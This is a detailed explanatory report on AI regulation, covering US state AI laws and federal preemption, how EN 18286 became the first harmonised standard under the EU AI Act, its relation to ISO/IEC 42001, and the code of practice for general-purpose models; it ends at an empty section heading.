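A federal law could override all of these state acts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois and California passed new ones in 2026. When Newsom signed SB 813 that September, Senator McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

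Developers have an interest in a single national rule, but not all of them want a weak one. Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strictest of Anthropic's own proposals on catastrophic risk. Even then, Anthropic would limit preemption to the specific functions the federal law takes over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators.

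The federal government instead reached a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court.

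The accord is not federal law, so it leaves the state acts in place. Its external auditors will need criteria, as the auditors in Illinois will. State law could give the accord a little force, because California's Attorney General could sue under SB 53 if a large developer falsely claimed that an outside auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk.

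## How a European standard comes to prove compliance with the AI Act

The AI Act relies on standards more heavily than the American state laws do. Its requirements for high-risk systems are mostly general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The legislature left the detail to European standards, and Article 40 rewards companies that follow them.

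The table shows the steps that EN 18286, a standard on quality management, went through. By early December 2026, it was apparently the only AI standard to have completed them all.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | 22 May 2023, replaced on 23 June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies and anyone who comments through them | From October 2025 |
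| Final vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment | European Commission | Summer and early autumn 2026 |
| Citation | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

About 29 of the 41 months had passed before the public enquiry began, so drafting was by far the slowest step.

### The Commission's request

The Commission made its first request, C(2023)3215, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so JTC 21 started work from a proposal that legislators were still changing. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025)3871, replaced the first request with one that follows the final text. The new request covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

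Under the request, standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, so a standard that only required companies to test carefully would probably fall short. Standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, so drafters do not have to include a promising new test for hidden bias while it is still experimental.

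The request also defines some terms. It defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats the share of correct answers as only one possible measure, because a useless system can still score well on it. For example, if five of 100 applicants are suitable for a job, software that rejects everyone classifies 95% of them correctly but finds none of the suitable ones.

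Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers, but they do not write the standards. They look for conflicts with the Act while the drafters can still fix them. The Commission also wants other public authorities to take part at every stage, to avoid objections after a standard is finished.

### Enquiry, vote and publication

The draft of EN 18286 that went to public enquiry is dated October 2025. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), a catalogue entry with the draft's opening pages, shows that JTC 21 uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with every requirement the AI Act places on providers. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. A provider must work out which legal requirements apply to it, give named people responsibility for them, and control how staff design, test and change the system. After the sale, it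 must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

A company does not need a separate quality management system to meet the draft standard. A medical device maker that follows ISO 13485, the quality standard for its industry, can add the new requirements to its existing procedures. One annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and another matches them to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the Act.

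After the enquiry, the final vote and publication, every CEN member has to adopt EN 18286 as a national standard without changing it. CEN's 34 national members include those of the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, so the same text becomes a national standard even in countries where the AI Act does not apply.

### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the AI Act, showing how far the standard can help a company prove compliance. Under the Commission's request, every harmonised standard must have such an annex. The standard must also clearly separate the clauses that a company needs for legal compliance from the rest. If the standard covers a legal requirement only in part, or leaves out a relevant one, the annex must identify the gap.

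CEN labels the annex "informative", its usual label for material that contains no requirements. A company should still read the annex first, because it cannot use the standard to prove compliance with a legal requirement that the annex leaves out.

The next table shows how such a match works by pairing some of the elements that Article 17 requires with clauses of the October 2025 draft. The pairings are based on the clause headings, and the table is not a copy of Annex ZA.

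| Element of Article 17 | Clause of the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Responsibilities of management and staff | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |
| Resources | 7.1 Resources |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 Verification and validation |
| Data management | 8.5 Data management |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
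| Reports of serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |

The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability. Article 17 does not mention the environment, so a provider could probably ignore that clause and still benefit from the standard under Article 17.

Article 17 requires a quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on dealing with risks, but JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on risk management, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The Commission's request forbids claiming that a standard covers a legal requirement if it only refers the reader to another standard. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove in some other way that it manages risk as Article 9 requires.

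A harmonised standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. If it defines a term differently without contradicting the Act, the annex must note the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails.

### The Commission's assessment and citation

After reviewing a finished standard, the Commission can refuse to cite it or add a restriction that excludes part of it from the citation. The review of EN 18286 took about three months. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cites the standard, according to Arthur Cox. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

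The presumption of conformity starts when a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, as the European Commission (2026) explained in a similar decision on standards for digital product passports. The presumption can later be limited or lost. Under the EU's general regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

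### What the presumption gives a company

Suppose a company sells hiring software in the EU in 2028 and follows every clause of EN 18286 that it needs for Article 17. A national authority suspects that the company does not test new versions thoroughly enough. The company can show that it follows the standard, so the law presumes that its quality management system complies. To overcome the presumption, the authority has to show that the company does not follow the standard or that Article 17 requires something more. If the company had designed its own system instead, it would have to explain how that system met each part of Article 17.

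The presumption depends on following the standard, so the company does not need a certificate to claim it. But a certificate from an auditing firm could help the company show that it follows the standard.

The authority could still investigate despite the presumption, and would learn little from it about the software itself, because a well-run company can sell software that rejects too many suitable women. Other laws also apply, so a rejected applicant could sue for discrimination however well the company had documented its procedures.

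The wording of Article 40 leaves some doubt about whether EN 18286, the standard for Article 17, gives a presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, the first paragraph of Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. In its 2025 request, the Commission likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, although it also asks for a standard on Article 17.

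The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, points towards a broader reading. It adds a paragraph to Article 40 that mentions a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in both sections. Arthur Cox reads the citation the same way. This reading is very likely to prevail, since there would otherwise have been little reason to cite the standard, but a court could still have to confirm it.

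### When a company needs an outside assessor

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, either the provider or a notified body must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. Article 43 sets out which procedure applies, and standards affect this for only some systems.

| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | How harmonised standards affect this |
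|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body | The provider may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications |
| Other sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | They do not affect who carries out the assessment |
| Products under EU product laws, such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | If the product law lets manufacturers that apply standards avoid a notified body, they must also apply AI standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2 |

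The seller of hiring software follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines the system's technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. If everything is in order, it signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. EN 18286 helps with the first check. For the others, the seller still has to rely on its own reasoning or on draft standards that have no legal effect.

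A seller of face recognition software, by contrast, cannot choose internal control without a full set of harmonised standards for Section 2, and must go to a notified body. EN 18286 does not change this, because it concerns Article 17. The notified body would also lack harmonised standards for Section 2, so it would have to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough, and two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same software.

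Suppose a toy contains an AI system that keeps it from hurting a child, and toy law lets a manufacturer that has followed the toy standards assess its own toy. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied AI standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2. Until these exist, the manufacturer would need an outside assessment.

A toy that meets the high-risk definition remains high-risk even if its manufacturer assesses it through internal control. The Commission took this position in draft guidelines in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), rejecting the argument of some companies that choosing internal control would take their products out of the high-risk category.

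Existing law already requires a notified body to assess some products, such as many medical devices. That body also checks the AI requirements and the quality management system, so the manufacturer and the assessor can both work from EN 18286. The amending regulation lets notified bodies under existing product laws assess AI systems on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. This leaves national authorities little time to process the applications.

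### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, produce standards that do not meet the request, or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Even then, the Commission can do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable time.

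Common specifications give the same presumption as a cited standard, and a company can also rely on them when it wants to avoid a notified body. But they are harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution and show it is at least as good. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the matching specifications.

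CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, so one of the conditions for adopting common specifications has been met for most of the ten subjects. But the amending regulation lists common specifications, along with standards, among the tools that were late. The Commission may have thought that writing them would take almost as long as waiting for JTC 21, since it would need many of the same experts. Companies might also have had to adapt their procedures twice within a short time, first to the specifications and then to the standards.

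Companies have another way to show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements without an AI standard. Many AI systems also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. If a system meets that law's essential requirements and the company's declaration of conformity shows this, the AI Act treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The 2026 amendments added this rule to the AI Act itself.

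### The delay and the new deadlines

In September 2024, seven months before the first deadline, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. In its second request, the Commission acknowledged that the subject was new and technically complex, but it gave them only until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request. The new deadline was hardly realistic, since the public enquiry alone normally takes 12 weeks.

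In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small drafting group to shorten the slowest step. Their technical boards also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC said that in that case, JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after the current one was published.

Skipping the vote means a standard could take effect with faults that national bodies had already pointed out, and companies that followed the faulty text would still have the presumption of conformity. The Commission's assessment reduces this risk, because the Commission can refuse to cite the standard or exclude a faulty part. But the assessment covers whether the standard fits the law, and a badly designed test might still pass.

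EN 18286 seems to have gone through the final vote anyway. CEN's catalogue records "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026. The entry does not give the result or the number of votes, so it is good evidence, but not proof, that the vote was held. If it was, the other standards may be the first to use the shortcut.

The pace has also drawn attention to how open the work is. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

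The European Parliament and Council gave companies more time because the standards were late. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. It postponed the duties by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council also pointed to missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. They expected keeping the original date to increase companies' costs significantly.

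In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The legislature instead made those two dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when they must comply, but the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. Under the amending regulation, the Commission is to have support ready "in due time", but there is no penalty if it does not.

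The postponement also increases the number of systems that can avoid the new requirements. The Act exempts any system already on the market when its duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this applies to the type and model, so a company could put one copy of its hiring software on the market in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. Frequent updates will probably limit the effect for software, because they can change the design significantly.

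The case for more time was reasonable. Without standards, a small company would have had to interpret phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" itself or pay lawyers to do so, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with its interpretation. But the delay also leaves people affected by high-risk systems without the Act's protection for longer, including applicants rejected by faulty software in 2027.

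### The other standards in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026. By early December, only EN 18286 appeared to have been cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as one of the first building blocks of a larger set. The table lists the main parts of that set and the latest stage for which each has a dated document.

| Subject | Document | Articles of the AI Act | Latest dated stage | Cited by early December 2026 |
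|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Adopted, July 2026 | Yes |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Working draft, October 2025 | No |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | National edition of the draft, July 2026 | No |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | In development, October 2025 | No |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development, October 2025 | No |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development, October 2025 | No |
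| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development, October 2025 | No |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development, October 2025 | No |

Some of the drafts have probably advanced since those dates. The draft on logging, the automatic records a system keeps of its operation, seems to have reached public enquiry. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) includes a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026, and the Slovenian standards body issued a similar edition of EN 18286 during that standard's enquiry.

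EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by about December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the first duties begin on 2 December 2027. Skipping the final vote would save a few months. But the Commission would have to assess several standards at once, and the standards on risk, data and accuracy involve harder technical questions than quality management does. Companies would also have little time to change their systems if a standard appeared weeks before the deadline.

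The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If important drafts are unfinished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a new one, as it did in 2025.

The amending regulation also requires the Commission to ask for further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together, so that a medical device maker, for example, does not have to test and document the same feature twice. The European Parliament and Council want these to build on the AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so most of them cannot be finished before the main set is.

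The amending regulation moves most AI requirements for machines into the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must write them into that law by August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may use standards cited under the AI Act to show that they meet the matching requirements in the machinery law.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed speeding up European standardisation as a whole. It wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and let other standards organisations help in urgent or highly specialised cases. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

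A four-year target would not have prevented the delay under the AI Act, because EN 18286 went from request to citation in less than four years and still missed the date the duties were originally due to apply. The proposal would also let companies use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is finished, which might have helped more. Under such a rule, the Commission might have given legal effect to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 months before the original deadline, though companies would have had to accept that the final text could differ.

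## Why international standards did not fit the AI Act

When the Commission asked for European AI standards in May 2023, SC 42 had already published standards on vocabulary and risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 followed that December. Europe usually adopts international standards where it can, so that a company can build a product to one standard and sell it in many countries. JTC 21 adopted several of SC 42's standards, but it wrote its own for the AI Act's requirements on risk management and quality management.

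### The usual route into Europe

Two agreements are meant to prevent duplicate work. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can decide project by project which of them will lead the drafting. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 gives the IEC priority over CENELEC, which normally offers it new European projects before starting them itself.

Both agreements allow parallel voting, in which national bodies vote on the same draft twice during the same period. Germany's DIN, for example, votes once as a member of ISO and once as a member of CEN. A draft that passes both votes becomes both an international and a European standard. If it passes only the international vote, Europe does not have to adopt it. CEN and CENELEC can also take over an international standard years after its publication.

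When CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard, they usually leave the text unchanged and add only a European foreword. If an EU law requires more, they can change individual clauses or add annexes. They added annexes to ISO 14971 to match it to the EU's medical device rules, and the Commission then cited the adapted standard. An international standard can therefore give a presumption of conformity under EU law.

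The table shows what happened to six of SC 42's texts.

| International text | Subject | European edition | JTC 21's own text on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | How machine learning systems are built | 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias | 2023 | prEN 18283 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | 2024 | prEN 18228 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | 2026 | EN 18286 |
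| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft, 2026 | prEN 18229-1 |

The logging standard went through a parallel vote from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the ISO draft (ISO, 2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), a newsletter article on AI standards, reported that it had reached the final draft stage by June. ISO then listed it in the last production steps, which take up to seven weeks, so it probably appeared during the summer. The standard describes what any AI system should be able to record and in what form. JTC 21's prEN 18229-1 covers the AI Act's requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight.

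ISO/IEC 42001 took longer to become a European standard. According to DIN, the European adoption project began in February 2025, 14 months after the international standard appeared, and ISO (2026) dates the European edition to 18 March 2026. A certificate may now refer to "EN ISO/IEC 42001", which looks much like "EN 18286", but the prefix EN only means that the document is a European standard. None of the six texts appears to have been cited under the AI Act by early December 2026, so none gives a presumption of conformity.

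### The Commission's objections

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standards bodies prefer to use international standards and develop new ones where the existing texts do not match the law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a paper from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, examined how well existing international standards match the Act. Its seven authors wrote in their own name, but the JRC also supports the Commission's work on AI standards, and JTC 21's drafts largely follow the paper's advice.

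The main objection is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The scope of ISO/IEC 42001, reproduced by the Estonian standards body EVS (2026), supports this reading because it describes the standard as helping an organisation to use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". The objection slightly overstates the difference, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, but the company decides how much weight to give it.

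The JRC also objected that the international standards cover organisations, while the AI Act regulates products. A company might sell hiring software, a credit scoring system and a chatbot under one ISO/IEC 42001 management system. An auditor would check how the company runs its AI work in general, perhaps using records from only one or two products, but the Act requires evidence of compliance for each high-risk product.

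A further legal objection is that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, because it does not require companies to do anything. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894, whose guidance any organisation can adapt to its own context, as ISO's *Information technology* (2024) explains. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but it lets a company choose its controls. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider. If it did, a company could exclude a control that the Act makes compulsory and still claim to meet the standard.

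The JRC thought a planned ISO/IEC standard on transparency could be a solid foundation, and that European standards for robustness, information security and conformity assessment could build on existing ones. It also found some useful clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. International standards fit the Act worst in risk management, where the JRC described their approach to objectives and definitions as very different from the one the Act needs.

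According to Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The proposal for a new quality management standard was approved that October, 17 months after the Commission's first request. The draft was ready for public enquiry a year later, so the wait before the project formally began was longer than the drafting. The JRC says the committees often struggled to agree on which new projects the Act required and what each should cover.

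### What EN 18286 took from ISO/IEC 42001

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went to enquiry, marks several clauses as versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison below uses that draft. JTC 21 has since renumbered some clauses and may have changed their wording.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of top management | Clause 5.1 | Clause 5.1, a modified version | Largely kept |
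| Records of faults and corrections | Clause 10.2 | Clause 9.6.2, identical wording | Kept |
| Objectives | The company sets objectives for its use of AI | Objectives must serve legal compliance | Changed |
| Safeguards | The company selects controls and gives reasons | The same requirements apply to every provider | Changed |
| Testing | A control on choosing and documenting tests | Test plans with limits for acceptable results | Made stricter |
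| Serious incidents | A control on informing users | Procedures for reporting to authorities | Added |
| Staff concerns | A control requiring a way to report them | The provider "can" set up a way to report them | Made weaker |

JTC 21 kept the parts about running a company: management's responsibilities, staff competence, documents and periodic reviews. The draft also takes five technical terms from ISO/IEC 22989, including "machine learning model" and "training", but uses the Act's definitions for terms with legal consequences, such as "AI system" and "provider".

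Most of the additions concern individual products. The provider has to turn the law into a list of specific requirements for each system, test the system against them, and keep technical documentation of the results. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring company from the earlier examples could keep one general procedure for testing software. Under the draft, it also needs a test plan for the hiring software, with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for judging the results.

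The draft of EN 18286 does not limit how many applicants a company's software may wrongly reject, so the company sets the limit itself. If it chooses 2% and the software wrongly rejects 5% in the test, an auditor can see at once that the software has failed. If it had chosen 10%, the same software would have passed, and the auditor would have had to look to the company's risk management for a reason to object. EN 18286 is therefore easier to audit than ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not define an acceptable product.

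The European text is less strict than ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting concerns. Under the ISO standard, a company has to justify leaving out the control for this. The draft of EN 18286 only mentions that a company could create a reporting process, although it recommends protection from reprisals if the company does. Article 17 of the Act does not require a reporting channel, which may be why JTC 21 did not require one.

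### How the draft on risk management differs from ISO/IEC 23894

The draft of EN 18228 differs more from its international counterpart. It went to public enquiry in 2026, and the enquiry in Germany closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the draft moves at the pace of EN 18286, the Commission will cite it only a few months before the first duties for high-risk systems begin.

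CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which contains the opening pages and the table of contents, describes the draft as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

| Subject | ISO/IEC 23894 | Draft EN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Guidance | Requirements, with some guidance |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm to people |
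| Dealing with risk | Options include insuring against it or accepting it | A hierarchy of measures to control it |
| Testing | No separate clause | A clause on test plans, real-world tests and reports |
| Fundamental rights | One of many things an organisation may consider | Within the scope throughout, with a separate annex |
| Acceptable level of risk | The organisation decides | The provider decides, using objective criteria |

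In product safety, a hierarchy of control normally puts removing a danger through design first, protective measures second and warnings last. The hiring company would first try to fix the software so that it no longer misread career breaks. If that failed, it might have a recruiter check the rejections. It could rely on a warning to customers only for any remaining risk, and insurance against discrimination claims would not count as a control.

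The draft JTC 21 wrote to replace an international standard for organisations seems to be based mainly on ISO 14971, an international standard for products. It takes the term "risk management file" from ISO 14971 and follows nearly the same steps in the same order, from risk analysis to the review of information collected after sale. It also keeps the familiar cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risk, and an annex deals with ISO 31000. JTC 21 added a clause on testing, much more on how to set criteria for acceptable risk, and material on fundamental rights.

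Like ISO/IEC 23894, the draft sets no acceptable level of risk, but it requires the provider to set objective criteria and evaluate both each remaining risk and the overall risk. Two companies could choose different limits for wrongful rejections, but each would need evidence for its choice. An authority could challenge that evidence much more easily than a choice the company had to justify only by its own objectives.

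### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth in the EU

Although an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a provider of high-risk AI no presumption of conformity, the provider can use the certified system as a starting point. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, compared the two standards in a webinar in July. It rated the overlap as high in six areas:

- scope and interested parties
- documents
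- management responsibility
- planning
- support, such as staff and resources
- performance reviews

BSI found the least overlap in controls on individual products. It called this its own assessment, and it sells certification and training to companies moving from one standard to the other. One of its slides also claimed that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI would need a third-party assessment, but sellers of hiring software, for example, assess their own products. Its finding on the overlap is more reliable, because notes in the draft of EN 18286 confirm much of it. The law firm CMS agreed in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that most organisations with existing ISO systems could adapt them instead of starting again.

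A certificate would mean that the hiring company already had trained staff, approved policies, internal audits and a procedure for correcting faults. It would still have to write a strategy for complying with the Act, set test limits for its software, prepare technical documentation, monitor the software after sale and be ready to report serious incidents. An authority could accept the certificate as evidence that the management procedures existed, but the company would have to prove separately that it met the other requirements.

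An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more useful to companies outside the scope of Article 17. A bank that buys credit scoring software, for example, is a deployer, meaning it uses an AI system without being its provider. ISO/IEC 42001 covers both companies that use AI and those that supply it, while EN 18286 is for providers. EN 18286 would also fit poorly for providers whose products are not high-risk. BSI estimated that they could apply about 47% of its clauses as written and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16%, which contain the core legal duties, would have little meaning for them.

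### The dispute over international or European texts

Many multinational companies would prefer the EU to use international standards first, to avoid preparing the same evidence twice. Some trading partners agree, and the US government has complained for years in its annual reports on trade barriers that the EU system favours standards from European bodies. World Trade Organization rules give this position some support, since governments and standards bodies are supposed to base their technical rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

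The comparison of clauses only partly supports the companies. An American company that sells hiring software and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not need a second set of rules on staff training or management reviews, because EN 18286 lets it extend its existing procedures. Most of its new work would come from the Act, which would require it to report serious incidents and prepare technical documentation even if Europe had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. A separate European standard mainly adds a second set of terms and, if customers ask for one, a second audit.

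JTC 21 could in principle have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 with changes. It would have had to remove the choice of controls, tie the objectives to the law and add most of the clauses on products. The result would have looked much like EN 18286, though foreign customers might have recognised it more easily by its ISO number.

The companies have a better case on risk management. ISO 14971 shows that an international committee can write a product safety standard that EU law accepts, so SC 42 could in principle have done the same for AI. But no such text existed in 2023, and an international project can take years. ISO/IEC 23894 would not have suited the Act's purpose, because it contains no requirements and focuses on the organisation's objectives.

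Supporters of European texts argue that fundamental rights cannot be settled in ISO, where each country has one vote and many members do not share Europe's legal commitments. The draft of EN 18286 partly supports this argument, because its definition of harm includes interference with the rights protected by the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. A provider judges how severe an interference is by considering how many people it affects, whether it can be undone and whether those people are under 18. ISO members outside Europe would have had little reason to accept definitions based on European treaties. All 34 CEN countries are parties to the Convention, although the Charter does not bind those outside the EU.

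ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, expects EN 18286 to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC helped write the standard, so it is not neutral, but the standard's compulsory monitoring and incident reports do go beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

The clauses on rights are less demanding than the definitions suggest. The draft of EN 18286 requires management to make someone responsible for ensuring that risk management covers fundamental rights. It says only that a provider "should consider" consulting the people affected. An example in the same clause calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment software, but a company could skip the consultation and still meet the standard. The draft on risk management includes an annex on judging interference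 with rights, but the annex is not binding, and the provider still sets the acceptable level.

Writing the standards in Europe made fundamental rights part of the risk process, which the international texts had not done in a binding way. The European standards do not define how much interference with those rights is too much. A company will judge that for its own hiring software, and an authority or a court may later disagree.

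## The code of practice that stands in for standards on general-purpose models

EN 18286 and JTC 21's unfinished drafts cover high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. Many of those systems run on a general-purpose model from another company, and Chapter V of the AI Act has separate rules for providers of these models. No European standard supports these rules, so most of the leading Western developers follow a code of practice instead. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

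### Articles 53, 55 and 56

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models of any size to document the model, give information to the authorities and to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

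Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. According to Kodama and Chen, these duties apply to every company that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times as high.

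Like the requirements for high-risk systems, these duties are general. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. The legislature chose codes partly because the duties for models began on 2 August 2025, only a year after the Act entered into force, and a standard was unlikely to be ready by then.

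Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let a provider rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the code a tool to "bridge the interim period". The Act does not specify what happens if the first standard covers only one duty, such as cybersecurity. The sensible reading is that a provider could still rely on the code for the other duties, since it would otherwise have nothing to follow.

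### The legal weight of following the code

*Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, but only for companies that follow a cited harmonised standard. The code has less legal weight. Its stated objectives include helping providers demonstrate compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence".

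The AI Office might doubt that a developer's tests would reveal whether its model can carry out a serious cyberattack. If the developer had followed a cited standard on testing, the Office would bear the burden of proof. A developer that has followed only the code can offer this as evidence, but it gets no legal presumption of compliance, and the Office can find the tests inadequate.

In practice, the Office would find it awkward to fault a company that had done everything in the code, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. On its web page for providers, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Fines for inadequate safeguards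 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The limit would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

A company may refuse to sign the code, but it must then show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the code. The Commission also warns that a company that doesn't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

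### How the experts drafted the code

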